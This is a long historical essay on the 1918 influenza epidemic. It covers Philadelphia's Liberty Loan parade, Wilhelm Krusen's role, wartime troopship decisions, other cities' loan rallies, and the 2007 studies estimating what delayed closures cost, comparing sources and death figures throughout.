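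The two lowest figures count civilians reported by their doctors, who had been required to report cases for only a week. Even so, these figures are too low for the eve of the parade. Penn Nursing's timeline lists 200 hospital admissions shortly beforehand, 123 of them civilians. PhillyVoice's 525 cannot include all the sailors, because the Navy Yard alone had passed 800 a week earlier. It may be the sum of the daily reports after 21 September.

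If the 70 deaths were among the 525 cases, more than 13 percent of the patients had died. Ordinary influenza never killed at that rate. Either the disease was far worse than the grip Krusen had described, or it was already widespread and doctors were missing most cases. Either possibility should have worried him, though he may have seen the figures only one day at a time.

This weakens the Influenza Encyclopedia's conclusion that neither Krusen nor any other official could reasonably have realised in late September that cases were about to surge. That conclusion rests partly on the small number of civilian cases. Nobody could have predicted the date or the number of deaths, but the published figures already gave careful officials a reason to avoid a crowd of 200,000.

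### The closures

Two days after the parade, Krusen said that the epidemic was "now present in the civilian population" and was beginning to resemble those in naval stations and army camps, according to the historian Kenneth C. Davis in Smithsonian Magazine. City and state health officials met that day and decided only to send a circular on prevention and treatment. On 1 October the city recorded 635 new cases, and Mayor Thomas Smith gave Krusen $100,000 in emergency money. Within 72 hours of the parade, every bed in the city's 31 hospitals was full.

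At noon on 3 October the acting state health commissioner, Franklin Royer, ordered all places of public amusement in Pennsylvania, including theatres, dance halls and saloons, to close at midnight. He also suspended Liberty Loan meetings and restricted funerals. He left schools and churches to local authorities, and Philadelphia's Board of Health immediately closed both. Hundreds of Philadelphians crossed the river to drink in Camden, New Jersey, until Camden shut its bars two days later.

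The *Inquirer* attacked the closures in an editorial on 5 October, asking "What are they trying to do, scare everybody to death?" and advising readers to talk of cheerful things instead of disease. On the same day, the *Evening Bulletin* defended the orders as necessary and attributed the rapid spread of influenza to "the assembly of people in mass". Jules Mastbaum, whose company controlled many of the leading cinemas, also supported the closures because he had found it impossible to keep sick people out of his theatres.

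On 7 October the city reported 5,561 new cases, but Krusen said the epidemic had peaked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (1918) printed his statement the next morning and, in an editorial headed "Stop the Senseless Influenza Panic", claimed that 99 percent of people who stayed calm would be spared. John Croskey, president of a local medical association, began a campaign against the scare and estimated that fewer than one patient in 200 died.

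Krusen's statement was nearly right about new cases, though it sounds like the false comfort that Barry describes in other cities. A later summary in the *Inquirer* put the peak in new cases at 4,166, on 9 October. The higher number for the 7th, a Monday, may include reports that doctors had not sent in over the weekend. Daily deaths kept rising for about another week, so families would have heard that the crest had passed before deaths peaked.

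The city could not bury its dead fast enough. Its only morgue had room for 36 bodies and held several hundred, and on 15 October ten trucks carried corpses from the morgue to the city's burial ground for the poor. Seminary students dug mass graves. The shortage of nurses was worse than the shortage of doctors or beds, and more than 2,000 Catholic nuns went into hospitals and private homes to help.

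By the last week of October the city was reporting a few hundred new cases a day, and its leaders wanted to reopen. Royer thought it was too early. Stetler writes that Krusen defied Royer, and the *Evening Bulletin* used the same verb in its headline, but the Influenza Encyclopedia says that Royer reviewed the figures and relented. The Board of Health allowed church services again from 26 October. Public schools reopened on the 28th, and theatres and saloons on the 30th. Police in West Philadelphia arrested 53 people for drunkenness the next day.

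### How many people died

Most accounts put Philadelphia's death toll at either about 12,000 or more than 13,000. Higher totals cover longer periods or count more pneumonia deaths.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,811 | Deaths attributed to influenza | From 30 September, into the autumn | Stetler |
| 3,087 | Further deaths attributed to pneumonia | The same | Stetler |
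| About 12,000 | Epidemic deaths | Late September to early November | Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia |
| Over 13,000 | Epidemic deaths | About three months | Stetler |
| 748 per 100,000 | Excess deaths | Mid-September to late February | Influenza Encyclopedia |
| Over 16,000 | Epidemic deaths | Six months | Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia |

The first two rows add up to almost 15,000, a total also found in many accounts. The excess death rate gives about 12,700 deaths if the city had 1.7 million people, as Stetler says, or 13,600 if it had 1.82 million, as in the 1920 census. Both estimates are lower than the six-month total in Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Influenza (“Spanish Flu” Pandemic, 1918-19)*, probably because they leave out the people who would have died in a normal winter.

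Sources disagree about the weekly deaths. Davis gives some 2,600 for the week ending 5 October and more than 4,500 for the next. Higgins gives just over 1,100 for the week after the parade, roughly 3,000 for the second week and well over 4,000 for the third. Stetler quotes a newspaper count of 4,596 influenza deaths in the seven days before 19 October, which fits Higgins's figures. Davis's figures seem to be dated a week too early, which makes deaths appear to have risen sooner after the parade than they did.

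Daily figures also differ between sources, which put deaths on the city's worst day at either 711 or 759. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a single-day toll of 1,700, but that is close to the peak for all of Pennsylvania.

### How much the parade contributed

Higgins blames the parade for the speed of the epidemic. He argues that Philadelphia's outbreak looked much like those in other large cities until the end of September, after which its death rate climbed faster than anywhere else in the country. Many towns held parades that day, but Philadelphia's was the largest.

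Barry told PhillyVoice that influenza takes 24 to 72 hours to incubate, and that cases surged on that schedule after the parade. But the hospitals were full within 72 hours, when people infected on Broad Street would only just have been falling ill, so many of the first patients must have caught it earlier. The parade probably sped up an epidemic that was already growing, and Barry said that many of the victims would have become sick anyway.

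Pittsburgh had an even higher death rate than Philadelphia, but its deaths were spread over seven months. Higgins suspects that coal smoke and industrial work had damaged people's lungs in both cities. The Liberty Loan parade could help explain why so many Philadelphians died at once, but perhaps not Pennsylvania's high total death toll.

### What doctors and editors did before the parade

Barry's most serious charge is that doctors foresaw all this and urged Krusen to cancel the parade, but newspaper editors refused to print their letters or reporters' stories about the danger. In his interview with PhillyVoice, he described "multiple letters from physicians not just asking, but demanding" that officials cancel it.

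If so, this is the clearest American case of self-censorship in the epidemic. It would also be very damaging to Krusen, because it would mean his colleagues had warned him of the danger. Penn Nursing's timeline and The Week's *A parade that killed thousands?* both say that doctors objected. But Barry's book is the best-known account of Philadelphia in 1918, and they add no new evidence if they took the story from it. Higgins notes that the book has relatively few footnotes. The *Inquirer*'s retrospective says that worried doctors asked for a quarantine, which is different from objecting to the parade.

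The charge that newspapers rejected doctors' warnings about the parade is plausible. Some doctors surely worried about the crowd, and the health department itself advised people to avoid crowds. Rejected letters would not appear in the newspapers, so their absence there doesn't settle whether doctors wrote any. An original letter, signed and dated, would show what the doctors asked for and when Krusen learned of it. A reporter's unpublished story, or an editor's note rejecting it, would provide similar evidence about the newspapers.

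Even if editors did refuse the letters, they may not have done so out of fear of the government. A week later the *Inquirer* openly attacked state and city officials for being too cautious, so it was hardly afraid of them on this subject. Its editors seem to have believed that talking about influenza made people ill. They could have rejected a doctor's letter in September for the same reason they gave in October, when the danger was much plainer. Loyalty to the loan drive may also have mattered, since the paper's story called the parade the first premonition of victory.

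### Who could have cancelled it

The Influenza Encyclopedia says that Krusen had no legal authority to cancel the parade and that the power ultimately belonged to Mayor Smith. Higgins points out, though Barry does not, that the state law that set up the health department let the mayor dismiss its director for any reason or none. Higgins considers it nearly certain that Smith would have fired Krusen for trying to stop the parade.

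Stetler writes that Mayor Smith was facing a charge of conspiracy to murder and spent his time with his lawyer, and that nobody at City Hall was directing Krusen. She concludes that this is why Krusen went ahead with the parade. Her account is hard to reconcile with Higgins's view that Smith would have dismissed a health director who disobeyed him. They could both be right if Smith ignored the health department but cared about a patriotic event in his own city, and he did attend the parade to review the marchers.

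The Board of Health closed every school and church in Philadelphia on 3 October, so the legal defence does not explain why it could not have restricted a crowd on 28 September, unless the law treated streets differently from buildings. Royer also had wide powers under a state law of 1905, as Krusen pointed out when he wanted the ban lifted. Royer used them to suspend Liberty Loan meetings five days after the parade, but not before it. The wording of the statutes would show whether Krusen, the board or the state could have acted in time.

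Krusen could have acted without any of these powers. He could have publicly asked Smith to cancel the parade, warned spectators a few days earlier, or asked the Navy to keep its sailors away. He might have lost his job for doing any of these, which is a reason to sympathise with him, but he still had a choice.

Higgins's view of Krusen has changed. Harbrecht's *1918 flu pandemic may offer lessons for today*, written when Higgins was a doctoral student, reported him as saying that Philadelphia suffered from a corrupt head of its Board of Health. In 2018 he argued that Barry had damaged Krusen's reputation on very little evidence, after only a cursory look at his career. Barry had called Krusen a "decent man" with no background in public health. Higgins prefers the explanation of Alfred Crosby, who put most of the blame on wartime crowding and the city's closeness to Boston. His 2020 article,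 "An Epidemic's Strawman", contests the blame put on Krusen, as its title suggests. His 2019 essay blames the parade for spreading the disease, but this is compatible with the 2020 article because Krusen may not have been able to stop the parade.

Thomas Jefferson University's *A Great Societal Challenge Returns Accompanied by Lessons (and Questions) From the Past* (2020) also defends an unnamed Philadelphia health official, evidently Krusen. It says his family had for years read hurtful and mistaken accounts of his failures, and that recent scholarship was correcting those accounts. Higgins was lecturing at Jefferson by 2019, so this defense may repeat his argument rather than support it independently.

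### War pressure and ignorance

The war made Philadelphia more vulnerable before anyone planned the parade. It brought about 300,000 extra workers to the city, many of whom lived in crowded boarding rooms, as well as the infected sailors. About 850 doctors, more than a quarter of the city's total, were away on war work, along with an even larger share of its nurses. None of this involved suppressing news, and cancelling the parade would not have changed it.

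Ignorance explains why Krusen and others thought the danger was small. Lewis's mistaken discovery made the disease seem familiar. Philadelphia had already had record rates of pneumonia that spring, which the city's doctors blamed on poor housing, bad sanitation and Black workers from the South who were supposedly unused to the cold. These doctors had grown accustomed to explaining away deaths from lung disease. The best evidence for ignorance is that officials changed course within a week. By 3 October the number of sick people had risen, and Royer and the board closed the city even though the war and the loan drive were continuing and Smith was still mayor.

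War pressure explains why a small but visible danger was not enough to stop the parade. Without a bond quota and a national campaign, officials could have postponed it for a fortnight with little embarrassment. Instead they accepted a known risk, and by the day of the parade Krusen knew that it might be a large one. They put the war ahead of public health, even if Krusen badly underestimated the harm. The Naval History and Heritage Command goes further and uses Philadelphia as an example of the United States covering up the epidemic. This is difficult to accept, since the city's newspapers were reporting the outbreak that September when the parade was held.

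Officials also overestimated how much the loan drive needed crowds. After the ban, nearly 200 volunteer speakers drove slowly through the neighbourhoods with megaphones and cowbells, asking people to buy bonds from home. Newspaper advertisements admitted that influenza had "broken down our plan of campaign" and told readers to go to a bank or their employer instead. Stetler says the city met its pledge, but she puts the amount raised at $72 million, far below the $259 million quota. The two numbers probably cover different parts of the drive.

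Some Pennsylvanians saw the war as a reason for more caution. Bethlehem, some fifty miles north of Philadelphia, made steel for the war. Higgins believes this was the only reason an ordinary mill town imposed what may have been the strictest quarantine in the country. Thousands there caught influenza, but only about a hundred died.

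## Troopships, the draft and other cities' loan rallies, autumn 1918

On 26 September 1918, two days before Philadelphia's parade, the US Army called off a draft because of influenza. Provost Marshal General Enoch Crowder, who ran conscription, cancelled the orders of about 142,000 men due at training camps in early October. The Army did not hide the reason, and the *Colville Examiner* printed it two days later. But the Army kept sending soldiers to France on crowded ships against its own doctors' advice, and in October President Wilson let the sailings continue.

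Ignorance explains much of what happened in Philadelphia but less of what happened here, because by late September the Army had reports from its own hospital at Camp Devens. The Influenza Encyclopedia cites official statistics of 9,329 influenza cases and 218 deaths at the camp by the end of the month. That death toll is far below the hundred a day that Roy Grist described, perhaps because Army clerks recorded many of the deaths as pneumonia. Even the lower count was alarming for a camp full of healthy young men.

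### The cancelled draft call

Cancelling the call had almost no effect on the Army's strength at the front, because a man drafted in October needed months of training and would probably not have fought before 1919. Bringing recruits in was also dangerous. According to an official Navy report quoted in *Combating an invisible enemy* (Dutton, Rhee and colleagues, 2021), "overcrowding, bad ventilation, interrupted sleep, and irregular meals" on the trains that carried recruits made them vulnerable to disease. The trains took them to camps of 25,000 to 55,000 men. A recruit who caught influenza there took up a hospital bed and could not train, so the doctors and the generals had the same reason to keep him at home.

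The Navy also stopped some movements when doing so would cause it little harm. In mid-September it held back 200 aviation recruits in Boston who were about to leave for South Carolina, and moved about 2,500 healthy sailors from a crowded pier to tents outside the city. The naval training station on Yerba Buena Island, in San Francisco Bay, cut itself off from outsiders. Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006), in *A Historical Assessment of Nonpharmaceutical Disease Containment Strategies*, count it among seven American communities that had at most one influenza death while their precautions lasted. They cannot prove that isolation protected any of the seven, but they think the case is perhaps strongest for Yerba Buena.

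### The troopships

Charles Richard, the Army's acting surgeon general, advised in late September that units with influenza should not sail until the disease had run its course. Other medical officers wanted a general pause in sailings at the height of the epidemic. The Navy's surgeon general acknowledged this in his annual report for 1919, which Dutton and colleagues quote, but wrote that military leaders were building up the force in France and "regarded it as essential that the design be prosecuted with unabated vigor."

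General Peyton March, the Army's chief of staff, was the leader who mattered most. Wilson called him to the White House on about 8 October and said that men Wilson respected wanted the troop shipments stopped. The main account of the meeting is March's own, in his memoir *The Nation at War* (1932). March replied that doctors examined the men before they boarded and that the sick stayed behind. He said that a soldier who died on the way had done his part as surely as one who died in France. He also warned that the weakening Germans would take heart if they learned that American divisions had stopped arriving. Wilson agreed, then recited a popular rhyme about influenza.

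March wrote this fourteen years after winning the argument, so he may have made his side look better than it was. But the Navy report confirms that doctors proposed a pause and commanders refused one for strategic reasons.

The worst known voyage ended around the time of this meeting. The *Leviathan*, a former German liner and the largest American troopship, had left Hoboken, New Jersey, on 29 September with about 9,000 soldiers and 2,000 crew. Officers had taken sick men off before it sailed, but more fell ill within a day. By the time it reached Brest, France, on 7 October, about 2,000 people aboard had been ill. Death counts range from about 70 to nearly 100, partly because the doctors could not keep proper records. More soldiers died ashore in the following days. March may not have had these figures when he spoke to Wilson.

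Vice Admiral Albert Gleaves, who commanded the Atlantic convoys, reported that 8.8 percent of the soldiers transported during the epidemic fell ill, about half the rate on the *Leviathan*. He recorded 789 deaths at sea, probably about a tenth of them on the *Leviathan*.

Gleaves also explained why examining the men at the gangway, the precaution March was relying on, had not worked. Large numbers came aboard infected but not yet ill, so the doctors could not detect them, and the disease then spread in the crowded sleeping quarters. A man could pass the examination in Hoboken and collapse in the middle of the Atlantic.

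### The case for continuing to sail

March's best argument was that a pause might have prolonged the war. Dutton and colleagues put American combat deaths at 53,402. Most of these men died in the last six months of fighting, at roughly 2,000 a week. One extra week of war could therefore have caused more American deaths than all the recorded influenza deaths at sea, without counting French, British and German deaths.

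In early October commanders had good reason to think the war might last much longer than a week. The American offensive in the Argonne forest had begun on 26 September and was going badly, and General John Pershing, who commanded the American army in France, wanted replacements. Germany had asked Wilson for an armistice on 4 October, but neither Wilson nor March could know whether Germany was ready to accept Wilson's terms or only wanted to rest its army. The Allies were still planning a campaign for 1919.

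Ludendorff took comfort that month from influenza among the Americans, which is some evidence that the German command would have noticed a pause in troop sailings. News of a pause would presumably have encouraged him more, but he was already badly beaten, and it is hard to say whether it would have changed what Germany did.

The delay in sending the men would itself have mattered less. According to official War Department statistics, the American force in France grew from about 250,000 men at the start of March to about 1.6 million six months later, about 225,000 a month. (The figure of 85,000 sometimes given for March counts only the men who sailed that month.) At that rate, a two-week pause would have held back some 100,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of the number already there. Few men who sailed in mid-October can have done much fighting before the Armistice on 11 November, though General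 March could not have known that date.

The sailings also led to deaths on land. Dutton and colleagues report 15,489 influenza deaths among American soldiers deployed to Europe. Some of these men caught the disease on the ships or from soldiers who had just landed. Others would have caught it anyway, in France or in a camp at home if they had stayed behind. Nobody knows how many lives a pause in sailings would have saved, though certainly fewer than the total number of deaths.

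Given what March knew, I-can-wait arguments for a complete halt were not obviously stronger than his own.

March's case against smaller measures was much weaker. He defended the sailings as though the only alternative were to stop them all, but the Army could have held back infected units, as Richard asked, or put fewer men on each ship. It could also have isolated healthy units for a week before boarding, which would have exposed most hidden infections. The isolation would have delayed the flow of troops only once, by about a week, and need not have reduced it afterwards if the ports had room for the men.

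The public had no say in this because editors had agreed not to report troop movements. Parents could read that influenza had stopped the draft, but not that it had broken out on a ship in the mid-Atlantic.

### Loan rallies outside Philadelphia

Organisers of the fourth Liberty Loan were under pressure even where influenza was not yet a concern. In Portland, Oregon, they called 5,000 campaign workers to parade on 24 September because the city risked missing its $19 million quota. The Morning Oregonian (1918) complained of "war apathy" and printed an order to the workers about saving Portland from humiliation.

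Boston had to sell $129 million in bonds, according to the Gibson House Museum (2020), but it banned public gatherings on 26 September, two days before the drive opened. On 2 September, five days after influenza broke out among sailors at Commonwealth Pier, about 4,000 civilians, soldiers and sailors had marched in a "Win-the-War-for-Freedom" parade for Labor Day. As late as 21 September, the city's health commissioner, William Woodward, said the epidemic had probably reached its plateau. But the city's death toll rose from 19 to 334 in about a week, and so many doctors and nurses were away with the forces that the state could not care for its sick.

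Massachusetts was at the centre of the epidemic, and its officials discouraged loan rallies before Philadelphia held its parade. The local history blog Good Morning Gloucester reports that on 25 September a Massachusetts emergency committee banned all public gatherings, especially in view of the coming loan rallies and parades. "Banned" may be too strong for the state as a whole, since the Influenza Encyclopedia describes a proclamation that urged local authorities to close meeting places, and the *Boston Globe* called it a "State-Wide Call".

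Erie, at the other end of Pennsylvania from Philadelphia, held its own parade on 29 September. USA Today Network's *The story of Erie and the 1918-19 Spanish flu pandemic* reports 20,000 marchers from every school, club and industry in the city, with soldiers and sailors on leave in the place of honour. Philadelphia's parade had fewer marchers but far more spectators.

In Pittsburgh the state made the decision. Franklin Royer's order of 3 October, which also covered parades, came just after the city reported its first case. According to the Influenza Encyclopedia, Mayor Edward Babcock thought the order "too drastic" for a city with no epidemic, but his officials began enforcing it before the official text arrived. Without the order, he might well have let loan rallies go ahead.

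Some cities held parades well after the danger was clear. Joplin, Missouri, held one on 8 October, while the Red Cross there was beginning to mobilise nurses, according to the Civil War Virtual Museum's *The Influenza Pandemic of 1918 and Missouri’s Response*. President Wilson marched in a Liberty Loan parade in New York on 12 October, with the epidemic under way in the city. That day was Columbus Day, which he had also named Liberty Day for the loan. Dallas called off its Columbus Day programme because of influenza, according to the Dallas Evening Journal's *Columbus Day Program Off Due to Epidemic* (1918), though that programme may have had nothing to do with bonds.

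Elsewhere, closures disrupted the loan campaign although officials had made no decision about the loan itself. Houston authorities shut the theatres less than ten days after the drive began, so the Four Minute Men, volunteers who gave short patriotic talks to theatre audiences, lost their usual venue. The Houston Post (1918) reported that they had still addressed 137,800 people, and openly blamed the epidemic for the interruption.

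### Did St. Louis cancel its parade?

Philadelphia and St. Louis had contrasting health policies, and popular accounts often compare the two cities. There is little evidence, however, for the claim in these accounts that St. Louis cancelled its Liberty Loan parade.

St. Louis opened its campaign on the evening of 28 September, a few hours after Philadelphia's parade. At 7:49 whistles blew and Boy Scouts ran into the streets shouting "Extra!" They gave away 150,000 copies of a special edition of *The Stars and Stripes*, the army's newspaper, with an appeal to buy bonds. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (1918) also described signs on Olive Street marking a "road to Berlin", with the cost of reaching each German town, and a meeting of businessmen planned for 30 September. The parade in St. Louis that day celebrated a new line of river barges, not the loan. Guests from a luncheon marched behind the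 Camp Funston band to the river, where about 1,000 people were waiting.

On about 6 October, with some fifty cases reported in St. Louis, the city's health commissioner, Max Starkloff, did ask for the loan drive to be cancelled. The Influenza Encyclopedia's *St. Louis, Missouri* calls the drive "upcoming", but it had begun eight days earlier, so he may have meant a particular event. The encyclopedia does not record whether the organisers agreed. Two days after his request, the city banned all public gatherings, which would have ended any loan rallies too.

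The encyclopedia's essay mentions no parade, held or cancelled. Its editors, Navarro and Markel (2016), explain that they based the city essays on thousands of pages of newspapers and public health records, so the omission is some evidence that no parade was planned. St. Louis Magazine's *St. Louis’ response to the 1918 Spanish flu pandemic is making headlines* (2020), which tries to correct the popular contrast between the two cities, also mentions a parade only in Philadelphia. Perhaps St. Louis cancelled a smaller march in October and later writers misdated it to 28 September. A notice in a local newspaper would settle the matter. Until someone finds one, it is safer to say that Starkloff asked for the drive to be cancelled and that the city then banned gatherings.

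### Why officials decided differently

March and Crowder may both have considered how a delay would affect the front, and reached different decisions for that reason. Postponing a draft call would not weaken the Army's force in France that autumn, but halting the troopships would, because soldiers could only get there by ship.

Boston banned gatherings, but Philadelphia, Erie and Joplin held loan parades, which should have been easy to give up because volunteers could sell bonds door to door. Boston acted only after hundreds of deaths, when its hospitals were failing. Philadelphia's officials had seen far fewer deaths by 28 September, and Erie was far from the worst outbreaks.

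The number of local cases does not explain St. Louis's response. Starkloff asked for an end to the drive when the city had about as many reported cases as the lowest estimate for Philadelphia before its parade. He had eight more days of news than Philadelphia's officials, including reports of that city's closures. But officials in Joplin, in the same state, could have read the same news, and their city held a parade on the day St. Louis banned gatherings.

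Starkloff had also been preparing since about 20 September, when he asked doctors to report their cases. On 7 October he met in his office with the mayor, businessmen, school officials and the US Public Health Service and argued for closing the city. Several of them objected, but the group gave him the legal authority to do it. Krusen, by contrast, served a mayor who could dismiss him at will. But Starkloff was born Maximilian Carl von Starkloff, and people with German names had reason to be careful about obstructing a war loan in 1918.

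Even he gave way when a health measure threatened military supplies. On 9 November he ordered all non-essential shops and factories to close for four days. Federal officials worried about war production pressured him, and he amended the order to let work on war contracts continue.

Royer faced a similar limit in Pennsylvania. When Lancaster defied his closure orders, he banned trains from entering the city. When Pittsburgh's mayor announced in early November that the city would no longer enforce the orders, Royer only condemned him and threatened to prosecute businesses that reopened. The Influenza Encyclopedia concludes that Royer did not dare to isolate a large industrial city in wartime.

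## What the delays cost: estimates from 1919 to 2026

For most of the twentieth century, experts doubted that closing schools, churches and theatres had done much against influenza in large cities. Richard Hatchett, who helped to change this view, told Scientific American that it had been the conventional wisdom about 1918. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* (2006), which reviews the evidence behind World Health Organization recommendations, still cited a comprehensive American report that concluded that closures were "not demonstrably effective" in cities but might help in small towns and rural districts.

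The evidence for this view was weak. The three largest cities in Connecticut kept their schools open under medical supervision, and reportedly had lower death rates than two smaller cities that closed theirs. At one Chicago school, more pupils fell ill after a holiday than during term. Edmonton, Canada, closed almost everything without obvious effect. These comparisons could have missed a moderate benefit, and a city may have closed its schools because its outbreak was already bad.

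One early comparison did find a large effect. The University of Chicago housed two groups of student soldiers in similar buildings but kept them apart. In one group, officers told the men to report any illness and immediately isolated those who did, and 26 of 685 caught influenza. In the other, sick and healthy men mixed for several days, and 93 of 234 caught it. But the comparison shows the value of isolating the sick in a closed group, which is much easier than slowing an epidemic across a city.

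### The studies of 2007

In 2007, when fear of bird flu had made pandemic planning urgent, three teams tested the old view. They all used the excess death rate, which here means deaths from influenza and pneumonia per 100,000 people above the number normal for the season. Because this rate includes both diseases, it doesn't matter which one the doctor wrote on the death certificate.

*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compared 17 cities by how far the epidemic had advanced when officials introduced each measure. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50 percent lower than the other cities did. Their total deaths were only about 20 percent lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

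In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) used mathematical models to estimate how much the measures changed the epidemic's course. They had good information on timing for 16 cities and partial information for seven more. They estimated that the measures cut transmission by up to 30 to 50 percent in the most successful cities. Total deaths fell by less, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, because cities tended to act too late and reopen too soon. They also argued that people voluntarily avoided each other when many around them were dying, so the official measures did not cause all of the slowdown.

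The largest of the three studies, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), covered 43 cities with about 23 million people, from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919. Markel's team criticised the other two teams for relying heavily on secondary histories and for leaving out when cities lifted their measures. Its members read at least two daily newspapers for each city and any health reports they could find. They counted only legally enforced measures, which they sorted into school closures, bans on public gatherings, and isolation or quarantine.

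They then calculated each city's response time, measured from when its weekly excess death rate reached twice the normal death rate from influenza and pneumonia to when officials introduced their first measure. The number is negative if officials acted before the death rate reached that level.

Cities that responded faster had later, lower peaks and fewer deaths overall. But the relationship between response speed and total deaths was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the slower city always had more deaths. The faster half of the cities had a median of 451 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 580 in the slower half. That 22 percent difference is close to what Hatchett's team had found. The median peak was 46 percent lower in the faster half.

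Response time leaves much of the difference between cities unexplained. Indianapolis, Richmond, New Orleans and Pittsburgh all had a response time of seven days, but their death rates ranged from 290 per 100,000 in Indianapolis to 807 in Pittsburgh, the highest of the 43 cities. Grand Rapids, Michigan, waited 17 days and had the lowest death rate. Markel and colleagues also built a larger statistical model linking combinations of measures to weekly deaths, but acknowledged that it could not estimate how many deaths the measures had prevented.

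None of this proves that closures caused the lower death rates. Bootsma and Ferguson wrote that "causality will never be proven", because cities nearly always introduced measures as cases were rising and lifted them after the peak. A closure would therefore look successful even if the epidemic was about to decline anyway.

Markel and colleagues have a partial answer to this. Many cities had two peaks, and the second typically came after officials had lifted their measures. None of the 43 cities had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. This is the best evidence in the study because it compares each city with itself. It is not conclusive, because people probably relaxed their own precautions at about the time officials reopened the theatres.

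### Philadelphia and St. Louis

Popular accounts usually illustrate these findings with two cities. Markel and colleagues give the following figures for them:

| | Philadelphia | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded case | 27 August | 23 September |
| Excess deaths reach twice the normal rate | 25 September | 7 October |
| First measure | 3 October | 8 October |
| Total days of measures | 51 | 143 |
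| First peak in deaths | 16 October | 29 October |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 in the peak week | 250 | 30 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 in 24 weeks | 748 | 358 |

In the total days of measures, a day counts twice if schools were closed and gatherings were banned. St. Louis kept each measure in place for about ten weeks.

Many accounts give Philadelphia's excess death rate as 719 per 100,000 instead of 748. The lower figure comes from Hatchett and colleagues, who stopped counting on 28 December, eight weeks before Markel's team. The extra weeks probably explain most of the gap. But the two teams also disagree slightly about the worst week, which Hatchett's team put at 257 deaths per 100,000, so they must also have used somewhat different population figures or estimates of normal deaths.

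The length of Philadelphia's delay is harder to establish. Hatchett and colleagues found that the city took about 14 days longer than St. Louis to respond after its first reported cases. Medical Xpress (2007) reports that St. Louis acted within two days of its own first reported cases. But Markel's team calculated response times of eight days for Philadelphia and one for St. Louis, a difference of only a week. Counting from the first cases in their table makes the difference 22 days, since they traced influenza in Philadelphia back to August. The 14-day figure is a reasonable estimate of how long officials waited after learning of cases among civilians, but not a precise measure of how far the virus had spread.

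Using St. Louis for the comparison also favors the case for closures. Chicago never closed its schools, but its excess death rate was 373 per 100,000, almost the same as in St. Louis.

### The arithmetic of a two-week delay

Early in an epidemic, each group of patients infects a larger one, so the number of cases doubles at roughly regular intervals. If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies the number of cases by 2 to the power of *t/d*. For influenza in 1918, the doubling time was perhaps three to five days. A two-week delay would therefore multiply cases by about 25 if the doubling time was three days, or about 7 if it was five.

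The response times imply a one-week delay for Philadelphia, which would multiply cases by 2.6 to 5. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

These multipliers apply to the number of cases on the day officials act, and the final number of deaths does not grow in proportion. Philadelphia's worst week was about eight times as deadly as the first peak in St. Louis, but its total death rate was about twice as high.

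One reason is that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Coburn, Wagner and Blower (2009), in *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*, explain this with the standard model, which divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. The speed of the epidemic depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Coburn and colleagues report estimates of around 2 for the 1918 virus, ranging from 1.4 to 2.8.

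With a reproduction number of 2, the epidemic stops growing once half the population has had the disease, because each patient then infects only one other person on average. Cases continue to add up after that, because the many people who are already sick infect many more. In the simple model, an unchecked epidemic reaches about 80 percent of the population. So if 5 percent have already caught the disease, two more weeks cannot multiply that number by 25.

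Early closures also leave more people who can still catch influenza when the city reopens, and officials in 1918 had no effective vaccine to wait for. In this model, temporary measures could at most prevent the overshoot, so that the epidemic ends with about 50 percent infected instead of 80, a reduction of a little over a third. Real outbreaks in 1918 infected fewer people than the model predicts, partly because people avoided one another, so the exact percentages mean little. But the calculation shows why even well-timed closures might cut deaths by 10 to 30 percent rather than 90.

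If Philadelphia had matched the death rate of St. Louis, about 7,000 fewer people would have died. Attributing all of those deaths to Philadelphia's delay assumes that timing explains the whole difference between the two cities, which it almost certainly does not. A reduction of 10 to 30 percent in Philadelphia's roughly 13,000 excess deaths would mean about 1,300 to 4,000 fewer deaths. Even this range is only an illustration, because Philadelphia did eventually close and must already have gained some of the benefit.

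### Barry's objection to the New York and Chicago data

John Barry supports many of these measures but thinks that Markel's team got two important cities wrong. According to their study, New York was the first of 43 cities to act, with a strict quarantine that began 11 days before deaths reached the threshold, and Chicago tied for third. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), Barry argues that New York's quarantine never happened and that Chicago acted much later than the study reports.

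New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, told the *New York Times* in September 1918 that the city was using "strict isolation and quarantine". Barry found no trace of this in the health department's reports, which were detailed enough to count the laboratory flasks staff had washed. It does not appear in the Board of Health's minutes either. When Copeland and the official in charge of quarantine described their response to New York doctors that autumn, neither listed quarantine among the steps they had taken.

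Markel's team replied that the *Times* had reported three New Yorkers quarantined on a particular day, that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had also written of quarantined patients, and that Barry's own book described a quarantine. Barry answered that he had made the same mistake they had, because all these reports went back to Copeland. He thinks Copeland lied to keep up morale and to avoid looking weaker than Jersey City, which had just announced its own quarantine.

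Barry has the better argument about New York, because a quarantine of thousands of homes should have left records of inspectors and visits. The city may have isolated a few early patients and then given up, in which case Copeland's statement would be an exaggeration rather than an outright invention. If Barry is right, a reassuring statement from 1918 misled medical researchers almost ninety years later, because they relied on newspapers to learn what cities had done.

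Barry cites a Chicago health department report of more than a hundred pages. For the day on which Markel's team date the city's first measure, the report lists only a state ban on public funerals and an order for teachers to inspect pupils. Chicago closed its theatres and dance halls three weeks later, when deaths were at their highest. The economist Robert Barro notes that Bootsma and Ferguson had recorded similar measures in Chicago to those in Markel's data, though both teams could have made the same mistake.

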